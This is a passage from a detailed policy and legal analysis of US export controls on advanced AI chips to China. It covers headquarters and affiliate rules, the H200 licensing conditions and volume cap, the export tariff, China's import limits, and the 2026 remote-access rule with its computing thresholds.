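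Some in Washington thought BIS was closing a gap it had itself opened. Tech Times reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate two days before the guidance. Its author argued that the administration had in effect left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced chips. Citing Bloomberg, Tech Times adds that officials spent the following week arguing about whether their policy had created a loophole, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. (The article puts the gap at nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only about twelve and a half months after the May 2025 announcement.) NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* treats the loophole as a fact and attributes it to that announcement, but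 says the number of chips exported is unclear.

BIS has the stronger argument about the text, because the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until November 2026 and covered these sales throughout the period. The exporters argue that they lacked fair warning, because Commerce had said publicly that it would not enforce the rule containing the requirement, and took more than a year to explain that it meant only part of the rule. A company that sold to a Chinese subsidiary during that time probably broke the rules, but it has a reasonable case for leniency if it relied on the announcement in good faith.

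The question is settled for new sales. In the remote-access rule, BIS describes the headquarters test as an existing requirement and uses the same test to decide which cloud customers count as Chinese.

### Named parties and their subsidiaries

An exporter must also compare the parties to a transaction with the Entity List. Unlike the headquarters test, this check applies to companies from any country, and for many listed companies it covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods not on the control list. An H20, which falls outside 3A090.a and .b, can therefore need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List.

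Under a longstanding BIS policy, according to Miller & Chevalier, the controls applied only to the entities and addresses on the list. A listed company could set up a subsidiary with a new name, and the subsidiary could keep buying until BIS listed it too. For example, BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until two years later.

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to deal with this. The rule immediately extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed companies (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025). According to Paul, Weiss, the calculation includes direct and indirect holdings and adds together the stakes of different listed owners. A joint venture owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another is therefore covered.

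The rule made the exporter's work much harder. Checking a name against a list takes seconds, but tracing a private company's ownership across several countries can take weeks and may fail. Paul, Weiss notes that BIS acknowledged the government's screening tool was no longer adequate, since a search by name does not reveal owners.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, the White House announced a one-year suspension, which began on 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November 2026, the day the first suspension ran out, extends the suspension through 10 January 2027.

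BIS's notice gives no reason for the extension, but the timing suggests a link to trade talks with China. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that on the same day Beijing extended its own suspension of several trade measures by two months. These included tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American entities. The two governments had held a video call on trade the previous Friday. The future of the Affiliates Rule therefore seems to depend at least as much on trade negotiations as on the problem it was meant to solve.

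As of early December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically subject to its parent's restrictions. Unless BIS acts again, those restrictions will apply to it automatically from January. A seller signing a contract in December for delivery in February should check ownership now, because the rules in force at the time of shipment will apply.

The suspension matters less for advanced chips than for most other goods, because the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of every Chinese company, listed or not. The Affiliates Rule would mainly add three kinds of sale: sales of chips too weak to fall under 3A090, sales to affiliates of listed companies headquartered outside the D:5 countries, and sales to joint ventures in which a listed Chinese company owns exactly half and a foreign partner runs the business.

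### Military end users

BIS separately controls exports to military end users in China and several other countries. These users include armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies, and companies whose work supports military uses. The control covers many chips and computers below the 3A090 limits, so a workstation that a Chinese university could normally buy without a licence may need one if it is for a laboratory developing missiles.

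BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but a company not on it can still be a military end user, so the exporter has to consider what it knows about the company's customers and research. The Affiliates Rule would also extend this list to companies at least half owned by those on it, but BIS has suspended the whole rule.

### Three cases

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company orders servers containing B200s. The servers are classified under 4A090.a, and the seller needs a licence both because Singapore is one of the five added countries and because the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Before 19 November 2026, only the location of the parent's headquarters would have mattered in practice. The licence exceptions for weaker chips do not cover this sale, because the B200 is a data-centre chip above the 3A090.a limits.

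Even if the subsidiary ordered H200s, it could find it harder to get a license than its parent would. The easier review policy of January 2026 covers exports from the United States to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026), so a buyer in Singapore cannot count on it, although its parent in Beijing might. If the order were for servers containing only H20s, neither the destination nor the headquarters requirement for 4A090 would apply. But the letter Nvidia received about the H20 in April 2025 also covered companies with a Chinese parent, so Nvidia could not ship the servers without a license.

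Suppose a data centre in Malaysia owned by a US cloud company orders the same B200 servers. Malaysia is on the list, but the data centre's ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, so the shipment needs no licence if the required reports are filed. If the cloud company expects to rent more than about 333 B200s' worth of computing power at the site to Chinese companies, the separate restriction on rentals still applies. If it later sells the servers to a Malaysian company, the sale needs a licence because it is an in-country transfer to a buyer outside the exclusion.

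The answer is less certain if a Malaysian company owns the servers and the US cloud company leases all of them. The consignee is then Malaysian, and the exclusion would apply only if the US cloud company counts as the end user. The seller should get BIS's view before shipping, because a lease is easy to end and the servers would then be left with an owner that does not qualify.

Finally, a Japanese firm with a 30% Chinese shareholder orders B200 servers for use in Osaka. The firm has its headquarters in Japan, which is not a restricted destination. A 30% shareholder is not usually a parent, so the seller would not normally need a licence. The seller should still find out who holds the other 70%. If those shares are spread among thousands of small investors and the Chinese shareholder appoints most of the board, BIS could argue that it is the ultimate parent in substance.

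If the shareholder is on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would still not cover the firm after the suspension ends, unless other listed companies own a further 20%. But the seller should treat the connection as a warning sign and ask whether the shareholder will use the servers or receive them later. If the seller knows the shareholder will do either, the chips are for a Chinese company and need a licence, whatever the size of its stake.

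## Licensing chip sales to China

Under the case-by-case review that BIS opened in January 2026, the exporter must ship the chips from the United States, limit a chip's sales to China to half of its US sales, have an outside laboratory test each shipment, and vouch for the buyer's security and cloud customers. The US government also takes a share of the proceeds. Some sales went ahead on these terms, but by mid-November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping, and Beijing was holding back most imports.

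### Which chips and sales qualify

BIS limits the easier review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, except memory that the chip reaches over its external links. Exporters must count bandwidth to that memory as link bandwidth instead.

The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, is well below both limits. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, is much closer to them. AMD rates it at about 2,615 TFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000. BIS therefore seems to have set the limits to fit the AMD chip. A future chip could be about a third better than the H200 on both measures and still qualify. The B200 exceeds both limits.

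In its summary of the rule, BIS adds that the chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The amended regulation omits this requirement but has nearly the same effect, because it caps exports to China at a share of the chip's US sales, so a chip with no US sales has a cap of zero. This rules out designing a chip only for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, at least for chips that fall under 3A090. Chips launched after January 2026 would be excluded under the summary, but under the regulation they could qualify once American customers had bought some. An exporter with such a chip should ask BIS before counting on the easier review.

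Case-by-case review is available only for chips exported from the United States, which matters because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. BIS presumes it will deny a license to ship the chips directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States first to qualify for review. The detour makes little commercial sense, but it lets an American laboratory test the chips and American customs tax them.

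| Transaction | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to a company in Beijing | Case by case, with certifications |
| H200s from Taiwan to the same company | Presumption of denial |
| H200s from the United States to the company's subsidiary in Singapore | Presumption of denial |
| H200s that the company resells to another firm in Beijing | Presumption of denial |
| B200s from the United States to the company | Presumption of denial |

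The rule in the fourth row limits what a licensed buyer can later do with its chips. A buyer that no longer needs them cannot freely sell them to a competitor in the same country, because that sale would be an in-country transfer, which still faces a presumption of denial. The presumption also remains for the other countries in Group D:5.

### Supply for American customers

Suppose an exporter wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company that also runs a cloud business. The exporter applies through BIS's online system and either attaches the certifications or promises to submit them before the chips are shipped. If it does neither, BIS reviews the application under the presumption of denial.

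The exporter first reports the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, in-package memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explains any changes to the model since its launch. It also reports how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States.

The exporter must then show that the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. A late B200 delivery in Texas could therefore count against a sale of H200s to China. The exporter must also certify that making the chips for China will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

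These conditions are hard to meet when chips are scarce. TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 with closely related processes, so a production line making one could often make the other instead. Nvidia told investors in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026 that it was "experiencing certain supply constraints" as it prepared to ship both its Blackwell and Rubin systems. A certification could still be true, because the shortage may be in some other component and long waits may count as normal lead times. The safest chips to export are those already in a warehouse without an American buyer, because selling them uses no production capacity.

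BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

### The volume cap

The exporter must also show that exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what customers in the United States have received for use there. BIS measures both amounts in aggregate TPP, from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application.

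Say that American customers have received 400,000 H200s since the launch (an invented figure):

400,000 × 15,832 = 6.33 billion aggregate TPP

The cap is half of that, 3.17 billion, which equals 200,000 chips. If 185,000 have already gone to China, only 15,000 more are allowed, so the exporter's application for 20,000 is too large. It can apply for fewer chips or wait until American customers have received another 10,000, which would raise the cap to 205,000 and allow the full order.

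For a single model, counting chips gives the same result as counting TPP, and BIS's summary describes the cap in terms of shipments. BIS does not say whether one seller must count another's exports. The cap would have little effect if every distributor had its own 50%, so a distributor should assume that all exports of the model count and get the totals from the manufacturer.

Because the count starts at launch, an older chip has a larger allowance than a new one. The allowance stops growing when American customers switch to newer models, as they have been doing with the H200. Each model also has its own allowance, so exports of AMD's chips do not use up Nvidia's.

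The cap is a weak guide to how much computing power China gains relative to the United States. If American customers in the example had also bought a million B200s, their H200s and B200s would have an aggregate TPP of about 42.3 billion. China's 200,000 H200s would equal only 7.5% of that. But a Chinese company cares about how large a cluster it can build, and 200,000 H200s would make a very large one. BIS chose a relative test to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

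### The buyer and its cloud customers

In the certifications about the buyer, the exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List or under certain US sanctions. The buyer may not let any such organisation, or any military or military-intelligence end user, access the chips remotely.

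To support this, the exporter must get a description of how the buyer checks its customers and give it to BIS. The exporter must also describe the physical security of the buyer's site. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list the intended remote users that are located or headquartered, or have an ultimate parent located or headquartered, in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

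Such a list might be short for a cloud company in Europe, but for one in Hangzhou it would include nearly every customer. The rule has no procedure for adding customers who sign up after BIS grants the licence, so the exporter would have to agree with BIS on how to handle them, or the buyer could keep the chips for its own use. Keeping the chips is simpler, and it suits a company that wants H200s mainly to train its own models.

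The restrictions also cover models trained on the chips. If the buyer or end user rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that this provider will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS authorises the transfer. The provider must also not give a prohibited party remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

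Read literally, this conflicts with how several Chinese companies work. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. If it trained such a model on licensed H200s, it would need BIS's authorisation before publishing the weights, because anyone could download them and no licence could name all those people. A public chatbot raises a similar problem, since a company cannot easily tell whether any of its millions of users work for a military laboratory. BIS may not have had either case in mind, but an exporter should raise both before signing the certification.

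Most of what the exporter certifies under these conditions is information supplied by the buyer. An American seller can read the buyer's customer-screening policy, but it cannot monitor a data centre in Inner Mongolia for the life of the chips. The conditions are useful mainly because they put promises on record, so BIS can refuse the next licence or penalise someone if it learns that a promise was false.

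### Testing before export

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the license application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips on US customs territory. No company from a D:5 country or Macau may control it, and it may not own a stake in any party to the deal or earn anything from the sale beyond its fee.

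The laboratory can test a sample it chooses from each batch, rather than all 20,000 chips, to check that the TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter declared. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The exporter then loses the easier review until it finds another laboratory.

A test like this can show whether a seller has shipped a faster chip than the licence allows, but not where the chip will go after the sale. The risk of diversion therefore depends on the conditions placed on the buyer.

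BIS can still refuse a license even if the applicant provides every certification. It expected the change to add about 100 applications a year and estimated that its standard form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That estimate cannot include the time needed to gather the evidence.

### The government's share

In August 2025, before the January rule, the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia's chip was the H20. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan had produced no concrete results later that month. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had not published a regulation to implement it.

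In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 and similar chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. This time the government used a tariff to collect its share. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the president signed a proclamation alongside the January rule, imposing a 25% duty on advanced chips made abroad that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. Chips imported to support the American technology supply chain are exempt. Baker McKenzie infers that BIS limited its easier review to exports from the United States so that the review would cover chips on which the importer had already paid the tariff.

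A 25% tariff may not equal 25% of the sales revenue, because customs charges it on the chip's value at import. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it in China for $30,000, the duty would be $5,000, a sixth of the sale price.

The government had a legal reason to prefer a tariff. The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the courts have enforced the ban strictly. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax as applied to exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, not the cost of the services exporters used. A 15% share of export revenue looks much like that tax. The Export Control Reform Act also bars fees for processing licence applications.

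In August 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the arrangement. The government was selling something it controlled as a regulator, and a company that refused to pay could expect no licence. This weakens a possible defence of the arrangement, that the payment was a bargain rather than a tax because the companies had agreed to it.

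The tariff is easier to defend because it falls on imports, which Congress may tax and may let the president tax. But it applies to chips that will leave the country and exempts many that will stay, so a court that considered its effect rather than its form could call it an export tax collected on import. A company that pays the duty may be unwilling to bring such a case, however, because it depends on the government's goodwill for its next licence.

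### Licences granted and chips sold

The H20 arrangement produced very little revenue. Washington began issuing licences in July 2025, and a few of Nvidia's customers in China received them. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers that quarter, although Kress thought sales could reach $5 billion in the next one if geopolitical issues eased, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's filing, H20 revenue under the licences totalled about $50 million by late October 2025. The government's 15% share would have been $7.5 million. Nvidia had already taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer needed.

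AMD did somewhat better with the MI308, its own chip for the Chinese market. It reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

Sales of the H200 took longer to start but were larger. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In August, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still included no data-centre computing revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

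That is about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the sum would buy about 80,000 H200s. If customs had charged the tariff on the full sale price, the government would have collected $600 million.

Nvidia reported revenue of $7.88 billion from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong in the quarter to 26 July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. The figure covers all products, including those that need no licence, so it does not measure licensed sales. Nvidia also sorts revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer, so some of the goods may have gone elsewhere.

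On 17 November 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

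### Beijing's limits on purchases

Sales most likely halted because China was not letting the chips in. In January 2026, as Washington was easing its policy on the H200, Chinese customs officials told freight agents that the chip could not enter the country, according to Reuters. Chinese officials had also resisted the H20. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and the authorities then discouraged companies from buying it.

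Beijing later relaxed this position but did not drop it. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, attributes these details to the technology publication The Information.

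The split between training and inference makes sense for a government that wants to grow its own chip industry. Chinese chips do not yet match the H200, particularly for training, where developers also rely on Nvidia's software. Running finished models is less demanding, and steering that work to domestic chips gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large market while they improve their chips.

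By early November 2026, according to people who spoke to Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Because Hong Kong has its own customs border with the mainland, these chips have cleared US export controls but not Chinese import controls. If Beijing keeps to the reported ceiling of 200,000, at least 400,000 of the waiting chips cannot reach mainland buyers.

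The size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter to October. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales earlier, or the chips may be stock that no one has paid for yet. The two people who gave Reuters the figure may also have been wrong. Under the volume cap, that many H200s could be exported only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million.

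Chinese companies still want the chips. At the end of October a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which are too powerful for the easier review, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices make smuggling profitable, and they suggest that Beijing's limits now do at least as much as Washington's to keep H200s scarce.

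Some of the demand has moved to weaker products. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in its latest quarter, though some of the orders may not be delivered.

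## When renting computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence

A Chinese company that cannot buy B200s may be able to rent them. Until November 2026, neither the company nor the data centre needed a US licence for this unless the work was for weapons or military intelligence. Companies that supply or run data centres outside the United States now need a licence if a site rents out more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, about 758 H200s, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Rentals below that total still need no licence, and neither do rentals from data centres in the United States.

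### Why renting was not an export

The EAR control commodities, software and technology. In its January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS decided that a business selling computing capacity over a grid or cloud does not export any of these to its customers. The customer sends in a program and data and receives the results, while the machines that do the calculations stay with the provider. BIS therefore treated the arrangement as a service outside the EAR, and it took the same view in 2014.

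BIS reasoned similarly about software. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could host a program on an American server and let foreigners use it online without exporting it, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The 2009 opinion had little bearing on AI until BIS began to control AI chips in 2022. A year later, the headquarters test meant that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to buy H100 servers. But the subsidiary could still rent someone else's H100s in Singapore without one. BIS asked for public comments on this problem in its October 2023 rule but did not change its position.

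The first partial limit came on 13 May 2025, the day Commerce said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a separate policy statement, BIS warned that exporters could need a licence to ship AI chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew both that the provider would use the chips to train models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered providers that took on such work later and US persons who supported that work.

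This limit was hard to apply because a provider seldom knows what a customer's model is for. The customer may not know either, since a model trained to write code can later help someone break into software. The remote-access rule avoids this problem because it depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it rents.

Pressure for a broader rule grew during 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. It links the review to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By November attention had turned to Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies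 remote access to American chips.

Under the new rule, BIS still regulates only the movement and use of hardware, so the Chinese customer does not need a licence to log in. Some accounts, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), wrongly describe the rule as treating remote access as an export.

### Who needs the licence

Whoever exports, reexports or transfers new chips, usually the chip company, a server maker or a distributor, is responsible for the licence. They must have one if they know, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

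Suppose a distributor plans to ship 1,000 B200s to a Japanese operator in Osaka. Japan is not a restricted destination and the operator has no Chinese parent, so neither the destination nor the operator's ownership makes a licence necessary. If the operator says that a Chinese games company has reserved 400 of the chips, the planned rental is 400 × 36,000, or 14,400,000 aggregate TPP, and the distributor needs a licence. If the games company has reserved 300, the total is 10,800,000 and the distributor can ship without one.

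The operator might also decline to name its main customer. The distributor is then in a weak position, because BIS can infer knowledge from a decision not to find out.

BIS worded the control in terms of the data centre that receives the chips, not the chips that the Chinese customer will use. Read literally, it therefore covers all 1,000 B200s in the first version of the example, including the 600 for other customers. It would also cover servers that a Japanese bank orders for the same site a year later, if the Chinese rental is still running. If an operator has a large Chinese customer, its other customers could wait longer for new hardware.

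Renting through a middleman does not avoid the licence requirement, because BIS applies it to "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. If the Osaka operator leases its servers to a cloud reseller in Singapore, and the reseller rents them to a company in Hangzhou, the operator is supplying the Hangzhou company indirectly. How thoroughly the operator must check its customers to discover this is a separate question.

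The new control makes the most difference in places such as Japan and Europe, where a seller could otherwise ship B200s to a local company without a licence. Shipping the chips to a local operator in Malaysia already requires a licence because of the destination, so BIS can ask about the operator's customers when it reviews the application.

### Which hardware counts

The control covers chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and the related .z products, software and technology. Morrison Foerster note that it excludes high-bandwidth memory sold on its own under 3A090.c. Chips too weak for these codes should not count towards the total. A data centre could rent out 5,000 H20s to a Chinese company without approaching the threshold under this rule, though their combined arithmetic speed is close to that of 750 H200s.

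Under the new control, BIS also does not apply the usual allowance for small amounts of American content in foreign-made products. The allowance rarely helps with an AI server, because the chips account for so much of the price. It could otherwise help with a larger product, such as a prefabricated data centre that a German company ships with cooling, generators and a few racks of servers. The exporter must now consider the chips inside the finished product. According to Morrison Foerster, companies cannot rely on the allowance when there is knowledge of a forbidden use at any point in the supply chain.

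### How much 12,000,000 TPP is

Aggregate TPP is a simple sum. In BIS's instructions for licence applications, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, the applicant adds the TPP of each chip. To find how many chips of one kind a data centre can rent out, an operator divides 12,000,000 by the TPP of a single chip. For the H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

An operator can therefore rent out 757 H200s without a licence, for a total of 11,984,824. One more brings the total to 12,000,656.

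Nvidia's GB200 systems use a slightly faster version of the B200. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 of these GPUs at 720,000 TFLOPS for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, which is 10,000 per GPU, or 5,000 at the dense rate. Multiplying the dense rate by the bit length of eight gives each GPU a TPP of 40,000. The control applies only above a total of 12,000,000, which 300 GPUs reach but do not exceed, so it applies from 301 GPUs. Four full racks (288 GPUs) fall below the threshold at 11,520,000, while five (360 GPUs) exceed it at 14,400,000.

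| Chip | TPP | Most chips without a licence | Full 72-GPU racks without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | – |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | – |
| GPU in a GB200 system | 40,000 | 300 | 4 |
| GPU in a GB300 system | 60,000 | 200 | 2 |
| Rubin GPU | 140,000 | 85 | 1 |

The GB300's GPUs are no faster than the GB200's at 8 bits, but they are 50% faster at 4 bits. Because TPP takes the highest result, 200 GB300 GPUs have the same total TPP as 300 GB200 GPUs. A Chinese customer that trains its models with 8-bit numbers would get a third less useful speed from the GB300 GPUs, so operators have a reason to give such customers the older systems.

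The threshold is low for a company that wants to train a leading model, but it still allows substantial training runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. That cluster had about 32.4 million aggregate TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would take about 3,680 hours, or five months, on 757 H200s, a cluster under the threshold. It would probably take a little less because the H200 has faster memory and links. A Chinese company could therefore repeat a training run that attracted worldwide attention at the end of 2024 without anyone needing a licence. Leading developers now use far larger clusters, and a run that needs 50,000 H200s for three months would take more than 16 years on 757.

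TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that rents 700 H200s all year stays under the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it, even though the first gets more than a hundred times as much computing. Cloud providers often sell capacity by the hour and move customers between machines, so they need to track the highest number of chips that Chinese customers can use at once. A monthly average could be under the threshold even if the peak was over it.

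### Linked sites and several customers

BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a rental across them. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites whose network lets them run as one system, pooling their machines, spreading work between them and keeping copies of the same data. The connection between sites can be digital.

Large cloud companies' networks fit that description, since they keep copies of customers' data in several places and use software that moves work to wherever there is room. Such a company may have to add up its rentals to Chinese customers across a whole region, or even several. A small operator with two unconnected buildings can treat each separately, so the definition burdens the largest providers more. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves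 Chinese customers from the rest.

It is less clear whether an operator must also add together the rentals of different Chinese customers. For example, an operator with linked sites in Tokyo and Osaka might rent 300 H200s in Tokyo and 200 in Osaka to a Chinese carmaker, and 150 in Tokyo and 250 in Osaka to an unrelated Chinese games company.

| What the operator adds up | Largest number of H200s | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
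|---|---|---|---|
| One customer at one site | 300 | 4,749,600 | No |
| Both customers at one site | 450 | 7,124,400 | No |
| One customer at both sites | 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
| Both customers at both sites | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |

Because the sites are linked, the operator must add them together. Whether it needs a licence then depends on whether it counts the carmaker and the games company separately. If the sites were not linked, it would not need a licence, whether it counted the two companies together or separately.

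BIS's wording leaves unclear whether computing power is counted separately for each customer or added up across customers. Its description of the main control refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, which suggests a separate count for each customer. But BIS writes of "companies" when it discusses later changes of use and existing services. Wiley's summary uses "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's uses "companies". The word "aggregate" does not settle the question, since in the EAR it refers to adding up chips.

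BIS's purpose gives some support to counting each customer separately. It wants to stop a Chinese company from getting enough computing power to train an advanced model, and a carmaker and a games company with half the threshold each cannot do that unless they pool their chips. But a separate count would let an operator fill an entire data centre with Chinese customers, each just under the limit, and it would be hard to tell whether some of them were working together. Singular words in legal texts also commonly include the plural, which supports counting customers together.

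BIS has not said clearly that customers must be added together, but an operator should assume so until it gets an answer. It should certainly combine two subsidiaries of the same Chinese parent, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by opening a second account in another name. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider sending BIS comments, mainly on the threshold and how customers are added together.

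A Chinese company can also rent from several unconnected operators that don't know about each other, each of which could supply 757 H200s. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need fast links to each other, but it works well for running finished models (inference), because each site can answer its own users. The threshold therefore gives Chinese labs a reason to move training to China and keep inference overseas, and AIAIAI.FYI, summarising the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that they may do so.

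### When an existing site takes on Chinese customers

If a data centre crosses the threshold after its chips have arrived, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get the licence. If different companies own the building, own the servers and sell the cloud service, they need to agree by contract which of them will apply for it.

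In the Osaka example, the distributor did not need a licence to ship when the games company had reserved 300 B200s. If the games company asks for another 100 a year later, the operator needs a licence before agreeing, because the total would rise from 10,800,000 to 14,400,000.

Morrison Foerster add that the requirement applies even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original sale. It therefore binds a bank that takes over a bankrupt data centre and looks for new tenants.

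A data centre could also cross the threshold without taking on a new customer. If Alibaba bought a Singapore start-up renting 1,000 H200s, the start-up would have an ultimate parent in China from the day of the purchase. BIS could then treat the data centre as having begun to supply a Chinese company, in which case the operator would have to get a licence or cut the rental to 757 chips. The operator therefore needs a contract term requiring the start-up to give notice before a sale closes.

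### The exception for recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems matters a great deal to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which need large numbers of chips to decide which video or product to show each user. A data centre could rent ByteDance 5,000 B200s for that purpose without a licence, though the chips themselves might still need an export licence because of their destination.

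The same B200s can train a chatbot. If ByteDance used them for video recommendations during the day and for a language model at night, the exception would not cover the language model. The operator can see how many chips the customer is using and how much power they draw, but it usually cannot see what kind of model is running, so it has to rely on what the customer tells it. Recommender systems and language models are also becoming more alike technically, as companies build both with the same kinds of large neural network.

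BIS's view that recommender systems are less of a threat is plausible for a system that ranks products in an online shop, but harder to accept for social media. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers the rule addresses, and a recommender system determines which posts reach millions of people. The exception is easier to defend on practical grounds, because it exempts a large commercial use that does little to help a company train a general-purpose model, provided that operators can keep the two uses separate.

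### How BIS judges applications

When renting computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence, BIS reviews the application case by case. If the company wants to buy the chips for its own Japanese subsidiary, BIS applies a presumption of denial. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting B200s in Osaka than of buying them.

A reasonable argument for this difference is that a provider can end a rental in minutes if the customer breaks its terms, while no one can recall a chip after a sale. The provider also keeps records that BIS can ask for as a condition of the licence. But a customer that has finished training a model can download it and keep it even if the provider ends the contract.

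BIS does not yet have a record of decisions under the rule, so operators cannot say how likely they are to get a licence. Based on its stated concerns, BIS might approve a large rental for drug discovery and refuse one for a leading AI lab, but this is a guess. Operators also have to plan for delay. A customer that needs chips next month may prefer to rent fewer chips than the threshold from each of several providers.

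### Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies

Data centres that exceeded the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. They must "obtain" the licence by then, so a pending application may not be enough. Under the EAR, the government has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on 19 November could still be waiting for an answer on 17 February.

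Shipments already on their way follow a different timetable. Those that qualify must arrive by 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

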